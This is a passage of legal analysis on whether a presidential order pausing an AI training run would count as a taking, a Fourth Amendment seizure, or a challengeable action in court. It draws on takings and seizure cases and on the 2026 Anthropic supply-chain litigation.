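*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) illustrates that division. A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one season, to support the price of raisins. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, but accepted that a limit on raisin production might have cost growers just as much without being one. Order A limits production, so a company could not use *Horne* to claim automatic payment.

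That would change if officials copied the model's weights for the government or reserved the idle chips for government use. An order reserving the chips would resemble the one that froze the silk, and the company might have a claim even if no official touched a chip. A president who wants to avoid paying should therefore leave the company free to use the chips for anything except the training run named in the order.

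For restrictions on use, the main test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could go on running the station and earning a reasonable return. It considered three factors:

1. How much the restriction costs the owner.
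2. How far it interferes with expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested.
3. What kind of government action it is. A physical invasion counts in the owner's favour, while a general programme for the common good counts against.

Temporary bans normally fall under the same test. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The landowners argued that losing all use of their land during that time alone entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended, but it suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of a building moratorium longer than a year. Order A would end long before that, but order B, the release hold, has no end date and might last longer than a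 year.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), however, the Supreme Court held that a rule that permanently deprives land of all economic value is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already barred the owner's intended use. South Carolina had prohibited David Lucas from building houses on two beachfront lots after he bought them for $975,000. The Court said a government could not avoid payment simply by declaring the use harmful.

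An AI company would have trouble relying on *Lucas*. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court distinguished land from personal property, whose owners should know that a new regulation might make it worthless. Chips are personal property. Weights are harder to classify, but a company would probably protect them as trade secrets, which the Court has recognised as property since 1984. Nobody knows whether the Court would extend the *Lucas* rule to trade secrets. An order to delete the weights would raise that question, but Order A wouldn't, because a paused run can resume from its saved weights.

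### A hypothetical halt costing $432 million

Suppose that a company worth $400 billion rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for a training run. These figures are invented. Order A leaves the chips idle for 90 days, and the company still has to pay the rent:

100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $432 million

A company that rents its chips could still have a claim, since a right to use someone else's property for a fixed time can itself be property. Pewee only leased its mine. But the $432 million loss assumes that the company finds no other use for the chips. If it could use half of them for something equally valuable, such as answering customers' questions, the loss would fall to $216 million.

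Under the first *Penn Central* factor, a judge would compare the loss with the value of the property affected. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as the property:

| What counts as the property | Value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $400 billion | 0.1% |
| A three-year contract for the chips | $5.26 billion | 8% |
| The chips' rent for a run planned to last 180 days | $864 million | 50% |
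| The use of the chips during the halt | $432 million | 100% |

The company would prefer the last row, but *Tahoe-Sierra* makes that very hard to defend, because any temporary ban destroys all the value of the period it covers. The government would prefer the first row, but it might not get that either, since the Court in *Penn Central* considered the station and its site rather than everything the owner possessed. The chip contract seems the fairest comparison, because it is the asset whose use the order restricts. A loss of 8 per cent is small by the standards of these cases. In *Penn Central* the Court noted that it had once upheld a zoning law that cut the value of a piece of land by 75 per cent.

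The company's main complaint would probably be that a rival overtook it during the halt. If investors then cut its value by a tenth, it would have lost $40 billion, more than 90 times the rent. That loss would help the company on the first factor, but it would have to show that the halt caused the loss. Even if it proved a taking, it might not recover the $40 billion. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a family for the loss of their corn-growing business after the government took the land it depended on. A court would more likely base an award on the value of using the chips for 90 days.

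The second factor is closer, but it slightly favours the company. The company invested when no federal law required permission to train a model, and it could reasonably have expected to finish. The government would argue that the company had reason to expect regulation, because its own industry publicly describes the product's dangers. It could cite the AI executives who backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. But supporting a slowdown that also binds competitors doesn't mean expecting to be stopped alone.

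The third factor favors the government because nobody enters the building and the order is meant to prevent harm, but that advantage depends on evidence. If officials can show that the training run was close to producing a model able to attack power grids, few judges would want to make the public pay for stopping it. If the evidence is weak, or the company had just refused a military contract, the order would look much more like making one company bear a cost that the public should share.

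Weighing these factors together, a court would be unlikely to call this halt a taking. The company would have a better chance if the government kept renewing the order, or if the training run was its only business and the delay ruined it.

### An unlawful order that may still cost money

The federal ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic shows that whether the government must pay for a restriction can be a very different question from whether it had the power to impose it. In March 2020 Congress barred some landlords from starting eviction cases for 120 days. After that ban expired, President Trump directed health officials to consider a new one, and on 4 September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prohibited landlords across the country from evicting tenants who had fallen behind on rent because of hardship. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules to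 stop diseases from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban by one month, and the CDC then extended it several more times.

In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the CDC's eviction ban take effect. It said the landlords were "virtually certain" to succeed in showing that the CDC had exceeded its powers. Landlords still owned their buildings under the ban, but the Court nonetheless asked whether a statute authorized it.

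Other landlords had meanwhile sued for compensation. The government argued that the CDC had acted without authority, so the United States wasn't responsible for the agency's actions. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case in 2022. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals of such claims, reversed by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

Judge Prost assumed that the ban was unlawful but held that an official's act can still be "authorized" for a takings claim if it falls within the official's normal duties, rests on a good-faith reading of a statute and doesn't defy an express prohibition by Congress. The CDC's ban met all three conditions. She also thought it unfair for the government to defend the ban in court for months and then avoid paying by arguing that it had never had the power to impose it. She ruled that making landlords house tenants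 who weren't paying rent was a physical occupation, much like making growers admit union organisers in *Cedar Point*.

Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that for more than a century the Supreme Court had refused to make the government pay for acts that exceeded an official's statutory power. In his view, the proper remedy was an injunction, which these landlords had never requested. He warned that compensation for this ban alone could approach $50 billion.

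In June 2025 the full court voted seven to three against rehearing the case, according to GlobeSt's *Federal appeals court allows landlords lawsuit over eviction ban to move forward* (2025). Judge Raymond Chen voted with the majority but called Dyk's reading of the precedents reasonable. According to Bisnow, he wrote that only the Supreme Court could clarify what "authorized" means in these cases. The Supreme Court has not had the chance to do so in *Darby*, because the government twice obtained more time to appeal and then let the final deadline of 3 November pass. In *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025), written for an apartment owners' association that had once been a party to the suit, Poist expected the two sides to negotiate a formula for damages.

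The decision doesn't make order A a taking. The landlords won by arguing that the ban forced them to accept occupants. They expressly gave up any claim based on restricted use, the only claim a company under order A would have. Even the occupation theory is open to dispute. Landlords in a different case told the Supreme Court that their own suit would have survived in the Federal Circuit, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* (2025).

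*Darby* matters more for orders that do take something, such as order C. If the Commerce Secretary honestly but wrongly believed that the Defense Production Act let him station officials in an AI company, the government might have to pay even though the order was unlawful. If the president relied on inherent power alone, there would be no statute to misread in good faith, and the company would probably get only an injunction. The same is probably true of an order that Congress had expressly forbidden. The government could therefore owe less for an order with no legal basis than for one with a plausible but mistaken basis.

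| Order | Who had possession? | Was it within the government's powers? | Did the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine closure, 1942 | The owners | Disputed, though the Supreme Court called it lawful regulation | No |
| Coal mine seizure, 1943 | The government, in name | Not decided in *Pewee* | Yes, $2,241.26 |
| Steel mill seizure, 1952 | The government, in name | No | Not decided |
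| Eviction ban, 2020–21 | Tenants, with landlords keeping ownership | Almost certainly not | Probably, under *Darby* |

### What happens to Douglas's argument

In the steel case, Justice Douglas argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure because only Congress can pay for one. He relied on *Pewee* to show that even a brief seizure is a taking. But he did not dissent in 1958, when the Court held that closing the gold mines for nearly 33 months was not a taking. If order A isn't a taking either, his argument about payment does not apply to it.

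The argument has also lost some of its practical force since 1952, because Congress set up a permanent fund in 1956 to pay court judgments against the United States. A company that wins a takings case no longer has to wait for Congress to vote separately on its payment. But the principle behind the argument survives in *Darby*, where Prost described the authorisation requirement as a way to stop officials from spending public money without Congress's approval.

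Losing Douglas's argument would not hurt the company much in a dispute over presidential power, because Black's and Jackson's objections don't depend on whether the government owes compensation. For the same reason, offering to pay the company in the example its full $432 million would not give a president the authority to stop the run. He would still have to show what law allowed him to do so.

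## Whether a halt is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and it also protects companies. Officials can seize property in the Fourth Amendment sense without owning it, running it or owing compensation for it, so a company that lost its takings claim could still argue that order A, the 90-day halt, was a seizure.

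The modern definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which defined the seizure of property as "some meaningful interference" with a person's possessory interests in it, meaning their right to hold and control it. Federal Express employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it without a warrant. Federal agents had seized the package by taking control of it, but the Court thought this reasonable because the package almost certainly contained drugs.

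In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the removal of a family's mobile home was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. In 1987 the owner of an Illinois trailer park had the home torn from its water and sewer connections and towed away. Sheriff's deputies, who knew there was no eviction order, stood by to stop the family from interfering. A lower court had found no Fourth Amendment seizure because the deputies weren't enforcing the criminal law and nobody had invaded the family's privacy. The Supreme Court held that the amendment protects property as well as privacy, and that it applies whatever an official's reason for interfering. A president therefore couldn't avoid the amendment by calling order A a safety measure. But the Court didn't decide whether this seizure was reasonable, and it expected many seizures to pass that test.

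### What the company can still do with its property

Order A would affect several types of property, and the company would keep most of its control over each:

- **Chips it owns.** The company can hold them, move them, sell them and use them for anything except the named run.
- **Chips it rents.** The cloud provider usually has possession, and the company has a contract for computing time. A judge might doubt that such a contract counts as a paper or an effect at all.
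- **Checkpoints**, the copies of the weights that engineers save during a run. The company can keep, copy, study or sell them, and can even use one as an unfinished model. It can't load one and continue the training.

A company ordered to pause AI training loses one use of property it still possesses, which is probably not a seizure. A driver who must obey a speed limit still has full possession of the car. If losing one use counted as a seizure, judges would have to review every fire-safety rule and stop-work order under the Fourth Amendment.

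The company's best reply is that officials can seize property just by keeping its owner away from it. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police stopped a man from entering his trailer alone for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant to search it for marijuana. They removed nothing. In its brief, the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that this was a seizure of the home, though a reasonable one, and the Supreme Court agreed. Under order A, however, the company's staff can come and go as they like.

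Some interference is also too slight to count as a seizure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Va Lerie v. United States*, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, held that police officers did not seize a bus passenger's checked bag when they took it aside, partly because they did not delay its delivery. An AI company could point out that order A causes a 90-day delay, but the delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and the company still has everything it already owned.

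Enforcing an order to pause training could be a seizure even if the written order is not. According to the treatise chapter *§ 7.02 Seizure of Property*, officers seize an office and its contents when they secure the premises and keep people from entering or removing things. If the company ignored the order and the president sent people to guard the data centre, that would be a seizure.

### Charities with frozen bank accounts

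The closest disputes concern American charities that the Treasury Department suspected of supporting terrorists. The Treasury used the emergency economic powers to freeze their bank accounts. The money stayed in the bank under the charities' names, but they could not spend it.

In 2002 a federal trial judge in Washington held that freezing the accounts of the Holy Land Foundation was not a seizure, because a freeze is temporary and does not make the government the owner. The D.C. Circuit (2003) noted on appeal that the judge had dismissed the charity's Fourth Amendment claim except for the part about agents who had entered its offices and removed documents and equipment without a warrant. Another Washington judge agreed in 2005 that a freeze is not a seizure.

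KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, was more successful. In February 2006 the Treasury froze about $1 million of its money while investigating whether it supported Hamas. KindHearts sent in 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury said it had misplaced. The freeze was still in force in August 2009, when Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009).

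Carr held that the freeze was a seizure. He thought the Washington judges had used the wrong test, because they asked whether the government becomes the owner, which is a question about takings, and the Fourth Amendment has a lower threshold. He agreed with a judge in Oregon that if holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes is a seizure, an indefinite freeze on everything an organisation owns must be one too. The government objected that no court in nearly a century had required a warrant for a freeze. Carr answered that the Supreme Court cases the government cited mostly involved property belonging to foreigners or foreign governments, and that nobody had raised the Fourth Amendment in those cases.

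The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also applied the amendment in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012). It dismissed the Washington rulings as unexplained and held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets. But it limited its decision to the Treasury's original designation of an American organisation inside the United States, and left open whether the same rule applies to designations made by executive order. A president who named an AI company in the order itself could argue that the ruling didn't apply.

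The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. According to the Charity & Security Network, the government decided in June 2012 not to ask the Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, later suggested in *When does a sanction become a seizure?* that Americans whose funds were locked in sanctioned software might have a claim like KindHearts', but acknowledged that Carr's decision was only a trial court's ruling.

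Carr's reading fits *Soldal* better than the Washington rulings do, but it doesn't follow that order A is a seizure. KindHearts could do nothing with its money, and the Ninth Circuit stressed that a freeze shuts an organisation down by design. A company under order A can still use its chips, serve its customers and pay its staff. Its argument that the order is a seizure would be much stronger if the order banned all computing at the data centre, or perhaps if the company were a start-up that had borrowed everything for one training run and had no other work.

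### Orders to delete, hand over or preserve checkpoints

An order to delete the checkpoints would come far closer to a seizure than an order to stop computing. In *Jacobsen*, the agent's chemical test destroyed a trace of the powder, and the U.S. Supreme Court said this turned a temporary loss of possession into a permanent one. It excused the loss because the amount was tiny and the powder was almost certainly illegal. A large model's only checkpoints could represent hundreds of millions of dollars of lawful work. The government might argue that the company's own engineers had deleted them, but the amendment also covers private people who act on the government's instructions. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that federal rules required railways to carry out.

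An order to hand over every copy would plainly be a seizure, since the company would be left with none. An order to hand over one copy is a harder case, because the company keeps the rest. In a 2010 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that copying computer data can be a seizure, reversing his earlier view. He described the power to seize as a power to freeze things as they are so that officials can examine them later. Copying someone's files, he reasoned, gives officials the same power, even though the owner can still use the originals. Kerr made an exception for copying what an officer has already lawfully seen, because such a copy only records the officer's observation.

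The main objection is that copying data takes nothing from its owner that the word "possession" normally covers. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers of some stereo equipment had not seized anything. In 2001 a federal judge in Seattle reasoned similarly that FBI agents had not seized the files they downloaded from a Russian hacker's computer, because the hacker could still access them. Critics can add that the law on searches already protects private information, so judges don't need to stretch the law on seizures.

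Kerr's argument is stronger for model weights than for serial numbers. The value of the weights depends on secrecy, and a forced copy ends the company's exclusive control. The government would probably demand the copy through a subpoena, which courts review more leniently than a physical seizure, but it would need a statute authorizing it to do so. Kerr's argument offers little help to a company fighting order A, however, because he was concerned with officials who gain control of information, and a halt gives them nothing to examine.

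An order to preserve checkpoints interferes least, since the company loses only the ability to delete or overwrite them. Companies have similar duties whenever someone sues them. Kerr has argued that the government seizes emails when it tells a provider to save a copy of a customer's account, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2022 because the customer could still use the account. If officials also barred the company from opening, copying or running the checkpoints, the order would look much more like the freeze on KindHearts' money.

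| Order | What the company loses | Is it a seizure? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one training run | One use of its chips and checkpoints | Probably not |
| Preserve the checkpoints | The power to delete them | Probably not |
| Hand over one copy | Secrecy and exclusive control | Disputed |
| Keep the checkpoints but stop using them | Every use of the files | Probably, if the court follows Carr |
| Hand over every copy | The files | Yes |
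| Delete every copy | The files, permanently | Yes |

### If a court did call the halt a seizure

The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable seizures, so the government could still win even if a halt is a seizure. But a seizure of personal property is normally reasonable only if officials first get a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause.

Officials would have trouble saying what they had probable cause to believe. Federal judges normally issue warrants for evidence of a crime, illegal goods, or property used or intended for use in a crime, and training a powerful model isn't a crime. Evidence that the company was breaking export or hacking laws would help, but a fear that the model will be dangerous fits none of the usual grounds. Carr faced a similar difficulty with the charity and left it to Congress to write a suitable standard. He was following a 1972 decision in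 which the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security, but suggested that Congress could adapt the warrant procedure. Congress later set up a special court for foreign intelligence surveillance, and it could create something similar for training runs.

Without a warrant, the government would need an exception to the warrant requirement, and the most promising is an emergency. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Treasury might sometimes freeze assets first to stop them from disappearing, and get a warrant afterwards. Officials could make the same argument about a model that was days from completion and that employees could copy to another country in an afternoon. That would justify a short halt while they applied for a warrant, much like the two hours in *McArthur*, but hardly 90 days without a warrant. Carr also noted that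 the Treasury had time to apply for a warrant because it had investigated KindHearts before freezing its money. Officials who had watched a training run for weeks would face the same objection.

The government could also invoke the "special needs" exception, which covers seizures that serve a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement where a warrant would be impractical. The Supreme Court used it to uphold roadside sobriety checks in Michigan, where the police stopped every car for an average of 25 seconds. Carr thought such programmes are acceptable partly because they treat everyone alike and limit officials' discretion, whereas the Treasury had singled out KindHearts on suspicion. Order A would single out one company in the same way. The related exception for closely regulated industries fits AI as poorly for seizures as it does for inspections.

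Finally, the government could ask the judge to weigh the danger against the burden on the company. The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach in the charity's case because the Treasury could freeze anyone's assets and nothing stopped it from getting a warrant. But in 2020 a federal judge in New York held that a freeze affecting some American investors would be reasonable even if it was a seizure, partly because they could apply for licences to use their property. Order A is narrower than either freeze and has an end date. If the government had solid evidence of danger and the company could appeal quickly, the order would have a fair chance of passing this test, although a court that followed the Ninth Circuit would still ask why there was no warrant.

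### Passing the test does not supply the power

The government tried to use the steel case against KindHearts. Its lawyers quoted Justice Jackson's statement that a seizure under an act of Congress enjoys "the strongest of presumptions", and argued that the Fourth Amendment might then not apply at all. Carr replied that they had confused whether the executive has the power to act with whether it has used that power in a way the Bill of Rights forbids. The steel case concerned only the power to act. Carr added that Truman's order had not deprived the steel companies' shareholders of any property interest, which is doubtful, since Sawyer took legal possession of the mills. But he was right that the Court had not decided the case under the Fourth Amendment.

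Even if a president persuades a judge that order A is not a seizure, or is a reasonable one, he still needs a statute or a constitutional power that lets him stop the run. As with inspections, a warrant wouldn't give him that power. In KindHearts' case, Carr found that the emergency statute covered the charity because the charity's president was a foreign national, but still held the freeze unconstitutional. Order A could easily have the opposite problem, satisfying the Fourth Amendment without any law authorizing it.

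## Challenging or defending the order in court

If a president orders a company to stop a training run and the company obeys without suing, it makes little practical difference whether the order was lawful. The 1952 rule protects a company only if a judge applies it in time, and order A, the 90-day halt, leaves very little time.

If the president relies on inherent power alone, the company could realistically keep training and wait for the government to act, since no statute would punish disobedience. If the order cites the Defense Production Act or export law, the executives would risk prosecution, so the company would almost certainly stop the run and sue. It wouldn't have to disobey first, because the Supreme Court said in a 2010 case about the regulation of auditors that people don't normally have to "bet the farm" by breaking a rule before they can challenge it.

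### Choosing the defendant

An AI company should sue the official who enforces the order rather than the president, just as the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer over Truman's seizure of their mills. People normally challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that law. Massachusetts had sued after losing a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. Four justices added that courts generally can't issue orders to the president himself about his official duties.

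A company can usually get everything it needs by suing the officials who would carry out the order, because a president can't enforce a halt alone. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on Trump's directive that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. Government lawyers objected that she couldn't issue a declaration against the president. Citing the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Lin answered that Trump was not a party and that she was only stopping the agencies from carrying out his directive.

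*Franklin* also gives the government a way around the APA, which covers only final agency action. In the census case, the Commerce Secretary sent the president a report, and the president made the final decision. A president could similarly have the Secretary recommend a halt and then sign the order himself. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* suggests that this may be partly why the Trump administration relied so heavily on presidential orders. However, an agency would still have to enforce the halt, and the company could challenge that step.

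### Choosing the claim

If the Commerce Secretary issues the order, the company's best challenge is under the APA, which lets a judge set aside agency action that exceeds statutory authority, skips a required procedure or is arbitrary. The judge can therefore examine the agency's reasons as well as its power.

An agency action doesn't have to look official for a court to review it. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted an order on social media barring any company that does business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, and argued that Judge Lin should assume he hadn't meant what he wrote. She treated the post as final agency action, because otherwise an agency could escape review by acting without authority. A company ordered to halt training in a social media post could argue that the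 post is final agency action for the same reason.

Congress has exempted some decisions from the APA's chapter on judicial review, including those made under the 2018 export control law. A company challenging an export order would therefore need a constitutional claim or an ultra vires claim, which argues that an official acted without any legal power. Judges allowed ultra vires claims long before the APA existed.

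A president can weaken the constitutional claim by citing a statute. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others challenged the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which President George H. W. Bush had approved under a 1990 law on military bases. They argued that officials had broken the law's procedures and that Bush had therefore acted unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his power under a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished the steel case because Truman's lawyers had admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. The Court also said that judges can't review how a president uses discretion that a statute leaves entirely to him.

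Under *Dalton*, the company has a constitutional claim that a court will plainly hear if the president cites no statute, but if he cites even a weak one, he can say that the dispute is only about what the statute means. Title I of the Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president "allocate" resources when he considers it "necessary or appropriate". A judge might well refuse to decide whether a halt was necessary but could still decide whether "allocate" can mean "leave idle", because discretion to use a power doesn't include discretion to define it. The D.C. Circuit read *Dalton* in roughly this way in 1996, when it struck down Clinton's order on striker replacements, and the Supreme Court decided what the emergency economic powers meant in the 2026 tariff case.

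Courts have also used *Dalton* to end cases. In August 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel relied on it to reject a constitutional claim by groups that receive foreign aid money, which argued that Trump was unlawfully withholding funds Congress had appropriated. The panel treated the claim as a dispute about statutes that the groups had no right to enforce.

Anthropic had the same problem in California. It won its other main claims, but Lin rejected the one based on the steel case. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to stop every agency from using its products, and cited four procurement statutes in passing. Lin quoted *Dalton* and held that Anthropic hadn't shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his background constitutional authority.

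This defeat shouldn't worry a company under order A too much, because a president has an obvious interest in managing what his own agencies buy and no comparable role in a private company's training runs. But it shows that citing the steel case and the separation of powers isn't enough. The company would have to explain why each of the president's possible sources of power doesn't authorize the order.

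### A long pass

The Supreme Court made ultra vires claims against agencies look even less promising in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local landowning business had challenged a federal licence for a private nuclear waste storage site, although neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that such a claim succeeds only if the agency has acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. It also fails if the challenger had another adequate way to get to court. Kavanaugh borrowed a lower court's description of the claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football, and complained that litigants often present ordinary statutory arguments as ultra vires claims.

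Lawyers disagree about whether that standard applies to presidential orders. Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that the ruling could make presidential actions harder to challenge. Lawfare doubts this, because the standard is decades old and courts have long been more generous when the challenge is constitutional or concerns the president's own act. Lawfare's argument is stronger if the president cites no statute, since the Court didn't question the 1952 decision.

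Congress has excluded export orders from the APA, so a court might well apply Kavanaugh's test to them. The company would then need to show that the order does something the statute forbids. Showing that the statute, properly read, doesn't cover remote use of a model might not be enough.

| What the order relies on | The company's best claim | What the judge would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent power | A constitutional claim, as in 1952 | Whether the Constitution gives the president this power |
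| Defense Production Act, with an order from the Commerce Secretary | APA | Power, procedure and reasons |
| Defense Production Act, with an order from the president | A claim that he exceeded the statute | Whether the statute covers a halt, but probably not whether the halt was wise |
| Export law | Ultra vires, due process or free speech | Clear violations of the statute, and the company's constitutional rights |

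A hasty order is riskiest for the government to defend in the second row's situation and much safer in the third's. The government's lawyers would probably want the president to sign the order, cite a statute that gives him discretion, and avoid relying on inherent power.

### Notice and a chance to reply

The company should also claim that the government denied it due process, because this claim can succeed even when a judge defers to the president on security. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, near Navy training airspace. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them and remove what it had built. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

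In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this bar didn't stop courts from reviewing whether the procedure was fair. Because Ralls had property at stake, the government should have told the company about the proposed action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not review Obama's judgment about the danger.

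A chance to reply is especially useful when officials may have misunderstood the technology. In its memorandum against Anthropic, the Pentagon warned that the company could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained in court that it has no access to its models once they are on military systems, and the government produced no contrary evidence. Judge Lin cited *Ralls* and held that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before acting. An official who receives a worrying report about an unfinished model could similarly misunderstand the technology.

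Government lawyers would argue there was no time for a hearing before the order. Courts accept this when the urgency is real, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a hearing. The 12 June letter to Anthropic, which Harvard Law Review calls secret and issued without warning, would have raised the same question. As with a warrant, a judge might accept a short halt before the hearing but would be unlikely to accept a 90-day halt without one.

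A company that wins on procedural grounds may still be unable to resume training. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, when it listed the company as a Chinese military company. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place. An AI company could likewise win its case but remain under the pause order while officials hold the hearing they should have held earlier.

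### What a 90-day delay costs

A full trial could easily outlast the pause, so the main dispute would be over a preliminary injunction, a court order that protects the company while the case continues. To get one, the company must show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment can't make up for. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

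The day after Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused the companies' request to block it immediately, partly because he thought the owners could recover money later. Judge David Pine granted an injunction three weeks afterwards. The Supreme Court agreed with Pine that the case couldn't wait. Justice Black wrote that the seizure was bound to cause damage that was "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement", and he noted doubts about whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure.

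Order A would cause some losses that are easy to calculate, such as the rent on idle chips. It is far harder to put a dollar value on a lead that rivals erase in three months, or on researchers who leave for a company that is still training. Even the measurable losses may count as irreparable, because the government is immune from most claims for damages. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that financial losses are irreparable if the company has no way to recover them.

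If the government's lawyers told the judge that the company could sue for compensation later, they would undermine their own argument that a halt isn't a taking.

### Wind farms and the 90-day pause

Recent orders against offshore wind farms are the closest match for order A in length and effect. On 22 August 2025 the Interior Department, citing national security and other uses of the sea, ordered the Danish energy company Ørsted and its partners to stop building Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete. The developers said the halt was costing them more than $2 million a day. Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order a month later.

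On 22 December the department tried again, suspending work on five projects, including Revolution Wind, for 90 days. It cited classified military reports and said publicly that turbines interfere with radar. The developers kept their sites, equipment and half-built turbines but couldn't continue construction.

All five projects won injunctions, from four judges, between 12 January and 2 February 2026. The Norwegian company Equinor said it would probably have to abandon Empire Wind, off New York, unless work resumed by 16 January, because the project depended on ships that were hard to book. Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, ruled for the company on 15 January. The order against Vineyard Wind let 44 finished turbines keep running but barred the company from completing the rest, although the stated concern was about operating turbines. Judge Brian Murphy, in Massachusetts, doubted that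 logic. An AI company could make the same point if officials halted a training run because of dangers that would arise only when people used the model.

These cases are better evidence about interim relief than about presidential power. The wind farms stand on federal seabed that the developers lease under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, and the department's regulations allow it to suspend work for national security. The judges were therefore deciding whether officials had used an existing power properly. A company training a model on private land could make the better argument that officials had no such power.

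The wind developers had another advantage over AI companies. The government had studied their projects for years and approved them, so it had to explain its sudden change of mind. AI companies don't need federal approval for their training runs and have none, so they can't accuse officials of breaking an earlier promise. Even so, the wind rulings are strong evidence that a 90-day pause can cause irreparable harm and that a court can still review an order when the government invokes national security.

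### When judges defer on security

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It sued in California over the designation under a defence procurement law. The other designation came under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the procurement law. The Pentagon's case consisted of a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon's explanation changed during the lawsuit. The day after the designation became final, the official who had called Anthropic hostile emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

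Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the ruling. The ruling left a second designation in force, so Under Secretary Emil Michael could still call Anthropic a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

The D.C. Circuit had been far more deferential from the start. Its April order called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. It also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had treated the same question as decisive.

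On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Katsas thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

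*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

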